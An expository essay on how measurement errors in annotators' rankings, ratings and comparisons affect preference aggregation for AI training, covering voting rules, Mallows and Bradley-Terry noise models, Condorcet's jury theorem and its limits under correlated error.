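# How errors in measuring individual preferences distort the values aggregated for AI

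## How preferences are collected, combined and mismeasured

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective choice, ranking or score, as an election does. Developers of artificial intelligence also depend on it, because they train systems such as chatbots partly by asking people which behaviour they prefer, and those people do not all agree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such procedures, mostly takes the ballots as given. But a ballot, rating or click is a measurement, and it can be wrong because people misread, tire, guess or favour longer answers. Some ways of combining preferences lose accuracy gradually as these errors grow, while in others a small error can change the result. Which of these happens depends on the kind of error and on what the collective result is meant to recover.

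### How people's values reach an AI system

Developers most often collect preferences through comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. Developers use many such judgments to fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, so that chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In an early version, described in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a learning agent and picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declared them incomparable. The researchers left out the incomparable pairs.

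The training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the final stage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Leading models now go through many rounds of training. When the penalty is weak, a minor mistake in the reward model can grow during the final stage, because even a small gap in score between two responses can shift a large amount of probability from one to the other (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026).

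Developers can also ask annotators to rate a single response, for instance for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, and then take the mean or median across annotators. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists further formats: approvals, full or partial rankings, imprecise ratings such as "between 7 and 9", and free text that a language model converts into preference data.

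Constitutional AI moves the human input to an earlier stage. People choose a list of written principles, called the constitution, and a language model uses them to compare responses. The model receives a prompt, two responses and some of the principles, and the probability it assigns to each response becomes training data for the reward model. If many people help choose the principles, for example by voting, their preferences must again be aggregated. A mistake about which principles people support then affects every comparison the model makes using those principles.

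### One profile, four winners

Whatever the format, social choice theorists call the full set of individual preferences a profile. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns a profile into a collective choice, ranking or score; a rule that works on ballots is a voting rule. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves a classic result for two options and an odd number of voters: simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, always picks a single winner and never makes an option lose because it gained support. With three or more options, reasonable rules can produce different results from the same profile.

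Procaccia and Singh (2026), in *Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, give a profile that shows how far. One hundred voters rank five options:

| | 33 voters | 16 voters | 3 voters | 8 voters | 18 voters | 22 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | a | b | c | c | d | e |
| 2nd | b | d | d | e | e | c |
| 3rd | c | c | b | b | c | b |
| 4th | d | e | a | d | b | d |
| 5th | e | a | e | a | a | a |

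Plurality gives one point to each voter's top choice, and the option with the most points wins. Option a wins with 33 points, although 64 of the 100 voters rank it last.

The Borda rule uses the whole ballot. With five options, a first place earns 4 points, a second place 3, and so on down to 0. Option b wins with 247 points and c is just behind with 244. (Borda has a bearing on language models too, since under idealised conditions the fitting of a reward model orders responses by their Borda scores.)

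Instant runoff, also called single transferable vote, eliminates the option with the fewest first places in each round and transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot. Here it eliminates c first, with 11 first places, then b, then e. In the last round d beats a by 67 to 33.

Under Copeland's rule, an option gains a point for each rival that a majority ranks below it and loses a point for each rival that a majority ranks above it. Option c beats all four rivals, so it scores +4. Its narrowest win is against b, by 51 to 49.

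Kemeny's rule returns the full ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the ballots. A ballot disagrees with a ranking once for each pair of options that the two order differently, and the number of these disagreements is the swap distance. The ranking c, b, d, e, a has 357 disagreements across all ballots, out of 1,000 voter-and-pair combinations. Putting b ahead of c raises the total to 359, and no other ranking has a total below 357.

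Kemeny and Copeland agree on this profile because the majority preferences on all ten pairs fit into a single ranking, and both rules are pairwise-majority consistent, meaning they return such a ranking whenever it exists. Conitzer and colleagues use a profile where it doesn't exist. Of 23 voters choosing among three options, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Copeland's rule then produces a three-way tie, while Kemeny's rule returns the ranking B, C, A, which overrides the narrowest of the three majorities.

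Mean and median apply to ratings. Suppose the 100 voters had rated their first choice 4, their second 3 and so on down to 0. The mean would put b first at 2.47 and c next at 2.44, which are their Borda scores divided by the number of voters. The median, the middle value when the ratings are sorted, would be 2 for both. An advantage of real ratings is that they need not be evenly spaced, so a voter can report that the first choice is barely better than the second. But ratings also add a source of error, because two people with the same opinion may use a scale differently.

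### Error and disagreement

The example has so far assumed that every ballot was correct. If two of the 33 voters in the largest group had put c above b by mistake, c would have won under Borda, by 246 points to 245. If two of the 22 voters in the last group had instead put b above c by mistake, b would have beaten every rival head to head and won under Copeland and Kemeny. Neither mistake would have changed the winner under plurality or instant runoff, but other mistakes would. For example, if six voters had wrongly named e instead of a as their first choice, e would have won under plurality.

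People who work with preference data often use "noise" to mean three different things. To distinguish them, suppose 60% of a population prefers a short response and 40% prefers a long one.

The 40% disagree with the majority because they want something else, not because they are making a mistake, so a perfect survey would still find a split of 60 to 40.

Now suppose each person, whatever their preference, marks the wrong response one time in ten. This error is random because it is independent from one answer to the next and favors neither response. On average, the share for the short response falls to 58%, since 54 of the 60 people who prefer it mark it correctly and 4 of the other 40 mark it by mistake. With enough answers, the measured share settles at 58%, so the majority looks smaller than it is, but the short response still comes out ahead.

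Finally, suppose one in five of those who prefer the short response mark the long one because they take length as a sign of effort, while nobody errs in the other direction. The short response now gets 48%. This error is systematic, meaning that it pushes many answers the same way, so collecting more answers would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common systematic errors verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, and confidence bias, where annotators prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Fatigue might cause random errors, but it can also cause systematic ones. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, cites studies in which doctors' prescribing shifted systematically over the day as they tired. The chapter also lists habit, context and strategic answering as reasons why a choice may not match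 a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers reflect no preference at all.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reviews several lines of research that argue against treating disagreement as error. In one dataset of safety judgments, demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement between annotators, a pattern that random slips could not explain. Another study found that people often disagree about what follows from a sentence because the sentence itself is ambiguous. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds plural values as another source of disagreement, and argues that the way developers combine answers determines which interpretations the trained system learns about. Ambiguity can lead even annotators who share the same values to choose differently, for example because one imagined a user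 in a hurry and the other a student.

Standard RLHF, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one common preference. The data often cannot show whether this assumption is wrong. If each person answers a single comparison and the answers split evenly, everyone may be indifferent and guessing, or half the population may strongly prefer one option and half the other. Asking the same person the same question again helps, because a changed answer cannot come from disagreement between people, whereas different answers from two people could come from any of the three sources.

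### Two things an aggregate can be meant to recover

Whether a measurement error does damage depends on what the right result would have been. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting, which imply different right results. If some options are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks, as when one medical answer is correct and another is not, then each vote is a noisy estimate of the options' quality, and the purpose of voting is to infer that quality. If preferences instead differ from person to person, and nobody is wrong about their own, the purpose is to reach a compromise. The right result is then the aggregate that the true profile would have produced, meaning what each person actually prefers, free of measurement error.

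The true-profile target depends on the rule. If every ballot in the table above is recorded correctly, the target is *a* for plurality, *b* for Borda, *c* for Copeland and Kemeny, and *d* for instant runoff. A rule can therefore score well on this target without using the ballots. A rule that always chose *a* would recover its own error-free outcome every time, but it would be useless for finding a shared truth.

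The effect of random voting errors depends on the true margin between the options. Suppose 100 voters choose between two options by simple majority, and each vote has a one in ten chance of being reversed. If all 100 are trying to report the same correct answer, about 90 votes will be right, and the chance of a wrong majority is negligible. If the voters instead have different preferences, with 51 preferring c and 49 preferring b, as in the table, the same error rate gives c an expected 50.8 votes, with normal random variation of about three votes either way. Option c then keeps its majority only a little more than half the time. The true margin is wide when voters share a correct answer, but it can be very thin when they disagree.

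Some voting rules can be justified both as a way to find the truth and as a way to reach a compromise. Grossi shows that Kemeny's ranking is the one most likely to be correct under one simple model of voter error, and also the closest consensus, meaning the single ranking that differs least in total from the ballots. If the ranking is meant to find the truth, the main concern is how good the voters' information was, but if it is meant as a compromise, the concern is whether the ballots recorded what the voters wanted.

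### Three models of error

To calculate or simulate what errors do, researchers need a formula for how they arise. Three are in wide use.

The **Mallows model** applies to rankings. It starts from a central ranking $v^*$ and makes a ranking $v$ less likely by a constant factor $\phi$, between 0 and 1, for each pair of options that the two order differently:

$$P(v) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(v,\,v^*)}}{Z}$$

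Here $d$ is the swap distance and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\phi = 0$ every ballot equals the central ranking, and at $\phi = 1$ all rankings are equally likely. With three options and $\phi = 0.5$, a voter reports the central ranking 38% of the time, each of the two rankings with one reversed pair 19%, each of the two with two reversed pairs 9.5%, and the complete reversal 5%.

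In its basic form, the model assumes that all voters are equally error-prone. It also assumes that voters more often reverse options that are close together in the central ranking. In the example, a voter reverses the top two options a third of the time, but the first and last only 24% of the time. The central ranking can be a single truth that everyone is trying to report, or each person can have their own central ranking, which is their true preference. Both versions use the same formula, but only the first rules out real disagreement.

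Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, warn that if the model's dispersion parameter $\phi$ stays fixed while the number of options grows, ballots become steadily more accurate. By the formula they use, a voter with $\phi = 0.5$ reverses on average 30% of pairs when there are three options, 16% when there are ten and 4% when there are fifty. A simulation that adds options without adjusting $\phi$ therefore also reduces the error. They favour a normalised version of the model that holds the expected share of reversed pairs constant.

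The **Bradley-Terry model** applies to comparisons, and most reward models rest on it. It supposes that each option has a utility $u$, a number for how much the person values it, and that the chance of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u_A - u_B)}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ is choice consistency. At $\beta = 0$ every choice is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the better option ever more reliably. If A is worth one unit more than B, then $\beta = 1$ gives A a 73% chance and $\beta = 3$ gives it 95%. (The RLHF literature also uses the letter $\beta$ for a setting that controls how far training moves the model from its starting point, which is a different quantity.)

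In this model, people are most likely to choose wrongly when two options are close in utility, which is also when a wrong choice matters least. With $\beta = 1$ and a utility difference of 0.1, a person chooses the better option only 52.5% of the time. Applications usually assume that everyone has the same $\beta$, and standard RLHF also assumes that everyone has the same utilities. The formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the utility difference, so comparisons cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones unless something else fixes the scale of utility.

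In RLHF, developers choose the reward model $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable under Bradley-Terry. In practice this means minimising a loss that adds up, over all pairs of a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the quantity

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

When the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, the pair adds 0.05 to the loss. If an annotator mistakenly marks the other response as chosen, the pair adds 3.05 with the same scores.

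**Uniform replacement** is the simplest of the three. With probability $\varepsilon$, a random vote replaces the real one. In a pairwise comparison with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the recorded choice matches the true one 95% of the time, because half of the random votes are right by chance. A random ranking of five options matches the true one only once in 120 times. The model assumes that every vote is equally likely to be replaced, no matter who casts it or how hard the choice is. With one vote per person, though, it makes no difference whether everyone answers at random a tenth of the time or a tenth of people always do.

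Researchers sometimes combine these models. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* uses Bradley-Terry with a 10% chance of a random answer, so even when one option is far better, the predicted chance of choosing it is only 95%. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that replaces human judges with simulated ones, uses Bradley-Terry choices and then reverses some of the labels. Reversing 10% of comparisons does as much damage as replacing 20% of them with coin tosses.

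All three models treat errors as independent from one answer to the next, and none includes a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Researchers have to add one themselves. For example, one of the simulated judges in *B-Pref* gives extra weight to the end of each clip. Length bias can be added to Bradley-Terry in a similar way, as a bonus to the utility of the longer response. If the short response is truly better by 0.5 and the length bonus is 0.8, annotators choose the short response 43% of the time with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 5$ they choose it only 18% of the time, because a higher $\beta$ makes them more consistent in choosing the response that the bias favors.

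## Proofs about recovering a shared truth from noisy votes

When every vote is a noisy report of the same fact, independent errors tend to cancel, and mathematicians can prove how many votes it takes to recover that fact. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first such result in 1785.

### Majorities, means and medians

Suppose an odd number of people vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each person votes correctly with the same probability $p > 1/2$, independently of the others. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

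To prove the first part, add two voters to a group of $2k-1$. The newcomers change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both of them vote against its majority. Their chance of turning a wrong result into a right one exceeds their chance of doing the opposite by

$$\binom{2k-1}{k}\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^k\,(2p-1),$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half.

For the second part, note that the share of correct votes among $n$ voters has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/n$. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, gives

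$$P(\text{wrong majority}) \le \frac{p(1-p)}{n\,(p-\tfrac12)^2},$$

and the right-hand side falls to zero as $n$ grows. The actual probability falls much faster than this bound. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time produce a wrong majority about once in eight billion votes.

Now suppose that a recording error reverses each vote with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever option the person chose. The chance that a recorded vote is correct becomes

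$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon = \tfrac12 + (p-\tfrac12)(1-2\varepsilon).$$

The lead over one half is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, but stays positive as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The reliability of the majority depends on $n$ times the square of this lead, so the number of voters needed for a given reliability grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

If 101 voters are each right with probability $p = 0.6$, the majority is right with probability 0.98. If errors reverse 20% of the votes, individual accuracy falls to 0.56 and the majority's to 0.89. Getting back to 0.98 takes about 290 voters. The number of voters needed grows by a factor of 1.6 when the error rate is 10%, 6 when it is 30% and 25 when it is 40%. Majority voting therefore loses accuracy gradually under random error, and more votes can make up the loss until the recorded votes are close to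 random.

Unlike random reversals, errors in one direction can make a larger group less likely to reach a correct majority. In the earlier example of length bias, errors cut the short response's share of the votes from 60% to 48%. If the short response is the correct one, the bias changes only 12% of all votes, compared with 20% under the random reversals, but every change turns a right vote into a wrong one. A group of 101 then has a correct majority 34% of the time, a group of 1,001 only 10%, and a group of 10,001 almost never.

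With three or more options, a voter can be right less than half the time and still help the group find the correct one. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes List and Goodin's result that plurality voting finds the correct option in the limit of many voters if each voter picks it more often than any other single option. If voters choose the correct option 40% of the time and each of two wrong ones 30% of the time, replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of votes with random ones reduces the ten-point lead to $10(1-\varepsilon)$ points, so the correct option keeps some lead unless every vote is random.

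For ratings, the outcome depends on whether the rule takes a mean or a median. The mean of many independent estimates converges to the true value if the estimates are correct on average, but any systematic error remains in the mean. The median can resist some systematic error. *Jury Theorems* cites a 2021 theorem by Morreau showing that the median grade becomes reliable if the gap between the chances of grading too high and too low is smaller than the chance of grading exactly right. Under this condition, fewer than half of the raters grade too high and fewer than half grade too low.

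Suppose the true grade is 3, and 40% of raters give 3, 45% give 4 and 15% give 2. The mean is 3.3 and the median is 3, the correct grade. If another 7% of raters move from 3 to 4, the mean rises only to 3.37, but the median jumps to 4. A growing bias can therefore leave the median unchanged at first and then shift it by a whole grade.

### Errors with a common cause

Condorcet's theorem implies that a large electorate is practically infallible on any question with two answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann find this so implausible that they reject one of the theorem's premises, that votes are independent. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake if something has influenced them all. In their example, a government asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. If the published figures make banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will give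 the same wrong answer. A theory they all accept, or weather that gives them all a headache, can have the same effect.

Annotators comparing two chatbot responses are in a similar position. They all read the same two texts, so a fluent but false claim in one can mislead many annotators at once.

Dietrich and Spiekermann show that adding voters can make a majority less accurate. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are difficult, and each expert has a 0.99 probability of answering an easy question correctly and a 0.49 probability for a difficult one. A single expert is right 74% of the time. A majority of 101 experts is right about 71% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 51%, because a very large group is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the difficult ones.

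Their revised theorem weakens both of Condorcet's premises. Votes need to be independent only once the problem is fixed, where "the problem" includes every influence that reaches more than one voter. Competence becomes a number $p_\pi$ that varies with the problem $\pi$. It has to exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount, so accuracy of 0.6 must be at least as common as accuracy of 0.4. Under these premises larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but their reliability approaches

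$$P(p_\pi > \tfrac12) + \tfrac12\,P(p_\pi = \tfrac12).$$

If 80% of problems are easy and 20% are misleading, the limit is 0.8.

Reliability still rises because there are more easy problems ($p_\pi = 0.6$) than hard ones ($p_\pi = 0.4$). For any odd group size, the chances of a correct majority on an easy problem and on a hard one add up to 1, so as the group grows, the gain on one exactly offsets the loss on the other. Condorcet's original theorem applies to the surplus of easy problems.

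Random recording errors don't change the limit. Symmetric reversals move every $p_\pi$ towards one half but never across it, so with 20% reversals the group still approaches 0.8, but more slowly. More votes can compensate for the random errors but not for the misleading problems.

*Jury Theorems* describes a "fundamental tension" between the independence and competence premises, which makes it hard to rescue Condorcet's stronger conclusion by choosing them more carefully. Independence is plausible only if one holds fixed everything that influences several jurors, including a witness who lies convincingly. But given that witness, the typical juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence premise fails. If one instead averages over all the witnesses a juror might face, competence becomes plausible again, but the jurors' errors are correlated.

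The entry allows one possible exception, when every voter produces new evidence, such as several doctors each running their own test on a patient. Even then, something about the patient might spoil all the tests. Extra annotators who read the same pair of responses add interpretations of the evidence but no new evidence.

A small increase in copying can sharply reduce a group's reliability. In a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong that the entry cites, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability $q$ and otherwise judges independently. Suppose everyone's own judgment, including the leader's, is right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, another voter is right with probability $0.6(1-q)$, which is above one half only if $q$ is less than one in six. At $q = 0.15$, a very large group outvotes its leader's mistakes and is almost always right. At $q = 0.18$, it repeats all of them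 and is right 60% of the time. A language model that suggests answers to annotators would have the same effect as an opinion leader.

### Which rules are best guesses

With more than two options, the truth may be a full ranking. Condorcet imagined a voter who compares every pair of options, gets each comparison right with probability $p$, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. This is equivalent to the Mallows model with $\phi = (1-p)/p$, so $p = 2/3$ gives $\phi = 0.5$.

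Which ranking is most likely to be the true one, given the ballots? If the true ranking is $v$, the probability of seeing the independent ballots $v_1, \dots, v_n$ is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\phi^{\,d(v_i,\,v)}}{Z} = \frac{\phi^{\,\sum_i d(v_i,\,v)}}{Z^n}.$$

$Z$ is the same for every $v$, and $\phi$ is below 1, so the probability is highest for the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the ballots, which is Kemeny's ranking. Statisticians call this best guess a maximum likelihood estimate. Condorcet solved the problem only for two and three options, and the economist Peyton Young solved the general case two centuries later.

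The Kemeny ranking can be found without knowing $\phi$, but how much to trust it depends on $\phi$. In the hundred-voter profile from Procaccia and Singh's lecture notes, the Kemeny ranking has 357 disagreements with the ballots, and the ranking with *b* ahead of *c* has 359. The Kemeny ranking is therefore $1/\phi^2$ times as likely as the other, which is 4 times if $\phi = 0.5$ but only 1.2 times if $\phi = 0.9$.

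Kemeny's rule finds the most likely ranking, but the option at the top of that ranking isn't always the best guess about which single option is best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that the Borda rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, sets out a noise model for which Borda is exactly right. Voters compare the best option with each rival correctly with probability $p$, but order the other options at random. If *x* is the best of $m$ options, a ballot that ranks it above $s$ rivals has a probability proportional to

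$$p^{\,s}\,(1-p)^{\,m-1-s}.$$

Since $s$ is the number of Borda points that the ballot gives to *x*, multiplying the probabilities for all ballots shows that the option with the highest Borda score is the most likely to be best. In the hundred-voter profile, Kemeny's rule puts *c* first and Borda puts *b* first. If there is a truth to find, choosing between the two rules means deciding whether voters know anything about the order of the inferior options.

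Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common voting rules are maximum likelihood estimates under at least one noise model in which voters err independently and in the same way. Every rule that awards points by position qualifies, including plurality and Borda. In the model for finding a winner, each additional point that a position earns doubles the probability that a voter ranks the true winner there. The ballots are then most probable if the true winner is the candidate with the highest total score.

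They used a simple test to rule out other methods. If an outcome is the most likely one given each of two separate sets of ballots, it must also be the most likely given both sets together, because their probabilities multiply. Instant runoff fails this test when it is used to pick a winner. Suppose 13 voters vote, of whom 4 rank the options *a, b, c*, 6 rank them *b, a, c*, and 3 rank them *c, a, b*. The rule eliminates *c*, and *a* beats *b* by 7 to 6. Now suppose another 13 voters cast the same ballots with *b* and *c* swapped. The rule eliminates *b*, and *a* beats *c* by 7 to 6. But when all 26 ballots are counted together, *a* has 8 first places and *b* and *c* have 9 each, so *a* is eliminated in the first round even though it won in both sets separately.

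Instant runoff is a maximum likelihood estimate for some noise model when the aim is to recover a full ranking, but the model Conitzer and Sandholm use to show this is peculiar. Voters must place the worst option first far less often than they place the second-worst first among the remaining options, and so on up the ranking. Pivato's general theorem explains why such models can often be found. Apart from a technical condition, a rule is a maximum likelihood estimate for some noise model exactly when each ballot gives points to each possible outcome and the outcome with the most points wins. The points are logarithms of probabilities. That a rule fits this description is therefore only a weak reason to use it until someone checks that real voters err in the way the model requires. If errors need not be independent, every rule is a maximum likelihood estimate for some noise model.

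### How many ballots are enough

In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) asked how many ballots a rule needs to return the true ranking with high probability. Under the Mallows model, no rule needs fewer ballots than Kemeny's with ties broken at random, and all pairwise-majority consistent rules, including Copeland, need close to that number. The number they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

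The proof starts from a single ballot that has two options in the right order. Swap the two, and the new ballot disagrees with the truth on at least one more pair, so it is at most $\phi$ times as likely. Adding up over all ballots, a voter is at most $\phi$ times as likely to get a pair wrong as to get it right. The correct order therefore has an expected lead of at least $\delta = (1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$, as a share of all ballots. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper relative of Chebyshev's, the chance that $n$ ballots fail to give a correct majority on that pair is at most $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. With $m$ options there are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so all the majorities are correct with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

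$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{m^2}{2\eta}.$$

When every majority is correct, every pairwise-majority consistent rule returns the true ranking.

Plurality does much worse at this task because it uses only first places. Under the Mallows model, the option in true position $i$ comes first on a ballot with probability proportional to $\phi^{i-1}$. With 20 options and $\phi = 0.5$, only about one ballot in 350,000 has either of the two worst options on top. Plurality has no information about their order until such a ballot appears. For $\phi = 0.5$, the table compares the number of ballots that suffice for any pairwise-majority consistent rule with a lower bound on the number plurality needs.

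| Options | Enough for 95% reliability, pairwise-majority consistent rules | Minimum for 75% reliability, plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 32 |
| 20 | 150 | 32,768 |
| 30 | 164 | 33,554,432 |

Borda's proven bound falls in between. Caragiannis and colleagues show that Borda needs at most a number of ballots proportional to $m^2\ln(m/\eta)$, but they do not show that it needs that many.

However, plurality is weak only at recovering the full ranking. A few dozen ballots are enough to find the best option, even among 30, because at $\phi = 0.5$ the best option gets about half of the first-place votes and the second-best about a quarter. Under this kind of noise, plurality is therefore adequate for picking one policy but not for ordering many responses by quality.

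The slow growth in the middle column is also partly due to how the Mallows model works. As Boehmer and colleagues warned, ballots become more accurate overall if $\phi$ stays fixed while options are added. To keep the share of reversed pairs at its ten-option level of 16%, $\phi$ would have to rise to about 0.83 with fifty options. The formula then gives about 2,300 ballots, compared with 182 if $\phi$ stays at 0.5. The level of noise matters more here than the number of options. Raising $\phi$ from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the number of ballots needed by nine, and raising it to 0.9 multiplies it by forty.

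All of this assumes that every ballot comes from the model. An adversary who can alter some of the ballots poses a different problem.

### When nobody knows the noise model

Real errors rarely follow the Mallows formula, so Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah also studied a weaker requirement called accuracy in the limit. A rule meets it if its chance of returning the true ranking approaches 1 as the number of ballots grows. Under the Mallows model, many rules do, including pairwise-majority consistent rules and all rules that award points by position, such as plurality and Borda.

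The rules can still disagree when the number of ballots is finite. In an example with 11 voters, 4 rank the options *a, b, c*, 2 rank them *b, a, c*, 3 rank them *b, c, a* and 2 rank them *c, a, b*. Majorities of 6 to 5 put *a* above both *b* and *c*, so Kemeny and Copeland return *a, b, c*. But *b* has more first places and more top-two places than *a*, so every rule that awards points by position and gives some weight to both counts puts *b* first. Such conflicts disappear with enough Mallows ballots.

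The results extend to other kinds of noise, as long as ballots become less likely the further they are from the truth by a suitable measure of distance. Caragiannis and colleagues worked out exactly which measures guarantee accuracy in the limit for all pairwise-majority consistent rules, and which guarantee it for a second family that includes the rules based on positions. Swap distance meets both conditions, as do two other common measures: the total number of places by which options have moved, and the largest move by any single option.

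In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah prove that the modal ranking rule, which returns whichever complete ranking appears on the most ballots, is accurate in the limit for every noise model of this type, whatever measure of distance the model uses. No other rule has this property within a very broad class that contains almost all well-known rules.

The modal rule can recover the true ranking despite a systematic error, provided that the truth remains the most common single ballot. Suppose the true ranking is *a, b, c* and 30% of ballots match it. Another 25% are *b, a, c* and 25% are *b, c, a*, because many voters overrate *b*, while the other three rankings share the remaining 20% equally. Only 43% of ballots now put *a* above *b*. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all put *b* first, and collecting more ballots makes that result more likely. The modal rule still returns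 *a, b, c*.

That condition is demanding, and the rule needs a very large number of ballots. With ten options and $\phi = 0.5$, a Mallows voter reports the true ranking about once in 300 ballots, and each of the nine rankings with one neighbouring pair reversed about once in 600. Telling these apart reliably takes thousands of ballots. With 20 options, the true ranking appears about once in 300,000 ballots, so in most surveys every ballot would be different and the rule would give no useful answer. The theorem is better read as a limit on the other rules, since none of them can recover the truth under every kind of noise that favours it.

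Similar results hold when voters only approve or reject options, although this gives less information. In *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2020) assume that there is a correct committee of $k$ options and that the set each voter approves is a noisy report of it. People could vote this way to choose a fixed number of principles for an AI system's constitution.

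If each voter approves each correct option with probability $p$ above one half, and each incorrect one with probability $1-p$, then the $k$ options with the most approvals form the most likely committee. The only rule that is robust to all distance-based noise is again a modal one, which picks the committee that appears most often as a ballot. Counting approvals is the next most robust rule.

Chamberlin-Courant is the least robust of the well-known rules. It gives a committee one point for every voter who approves at least one of its members, and it can fail even when the votes contain no errors. Suppose the correct committee is *a* and *b*, and every voter approves exactly those two. The committee of *a* and *c* also gets a point from every voter, so the two committees tie. The tie is reasonable given the rule's purpose, which is to give as many voters as possible a representative. But when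 used to find the best options, the rule discards most of the information in the ballots.

Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, studied how to find the single best option when workers each approve a fixed number of options. They found that counting approvals generally yields the option most likely to be best.

### Whether values have a shared truth

Every proof so far assumes that there is a correct answer. Duncan Black, the economist who rediscovered Condorcet's theorem in the 1950s, dismissed the idea that elections have one. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah call the assumption arguable for politics, where opinions are subjective, but a perfect fit for crowdsourced estimates of objective facts. Preference data for AI systems contain both kinds of question. There is a correct answer to whether medical advice is accurate, but there may be none to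 whether a joke is too crude, and annotators often have to weigh both kinds of question in a single comparison.

*Jury Theorems* replies to critics that the theorems require only that some fact settles the correct answer before the group starts to deliberate and vote. This fact need not be a universal moral truth, and a standard that a society has already constructed for itself would do. The entry adds that the real difficulty is often an ambiguous question. For example, it may be unclear whether voters should name the candidate who best serves the public good or the one who would satisfy the most citizens.

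This reply works well for some annotation tasks. If a developer has written a rule against giving dosage advice, annotators who check responses against it are estimating a fact about what the rule requires. But even a perfectly reliable majority would not show that the rule is good.

A different reply gives up the shared truth and lets each voter report on a fact of their own, such as which option serves their interests best. Suppose option A is better for 60% of a large population, and each person judges their own interest correctly 80% of the time. The expected share of votes for A is

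$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56,$$

the same as in the earlier example of 20% recording errors. The algebra is identical, so if both camps err at the same rate, a large enough sample will still find the option that is better for most people. The entry cites work by Miller and by List and Spiekermann along these lines.

I think this is the most useful reply for AI alignment, because it keeps the mathematics while dropping the disputed premise.

 

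The guarantee becomes weaker for two reasons. First, the margin now depends on how evenly the population divides, as well as on how accurate people are. With the earlier split of 51 to 49 and errors in 10% of votes, finding the right majority with 95% reliability takes a random sample of about 10,000 people. Second, a committee of a hundred can't add members to reach that reliability, because new members would change whose interests count.

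A majority vote also ignores how much is at stake for each person. If the aim is the greatest total benefit, the natural input is a rating of how much each option is worth to each voter. Independent errors that average zero then cancel when the ratings are added, even though the true values differ from person to person. The entry describes a theorem of this kind by Pivato, called statistical utilitarianism.

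Some voting rules can also be justified without assuming that there is a true answer to recover. According to *Condorcet's theory of voting* (1990), the procedure that Condorcet derived as a statistical estimate is also the only one that satisfies a certain set of modern axioms. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a more general equivalence: a voting rule maximises the voters' total utility for some assignment of utilities to ballots if and only if it is a maximum likelihood estimate for some noise model. The two are equivalent because a voter's utility for an outcome can be defined as the logarithm of the probability of that voter's ballot given the outcome, so that adding utilities corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

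These results support the choice of a rule, but not the guarantees about error. The utilities in the equivalence are chosen to make the algebra work and may be far from what people feel. And if there is no true ranking, a proof that 150 ballots recover it does not apply.

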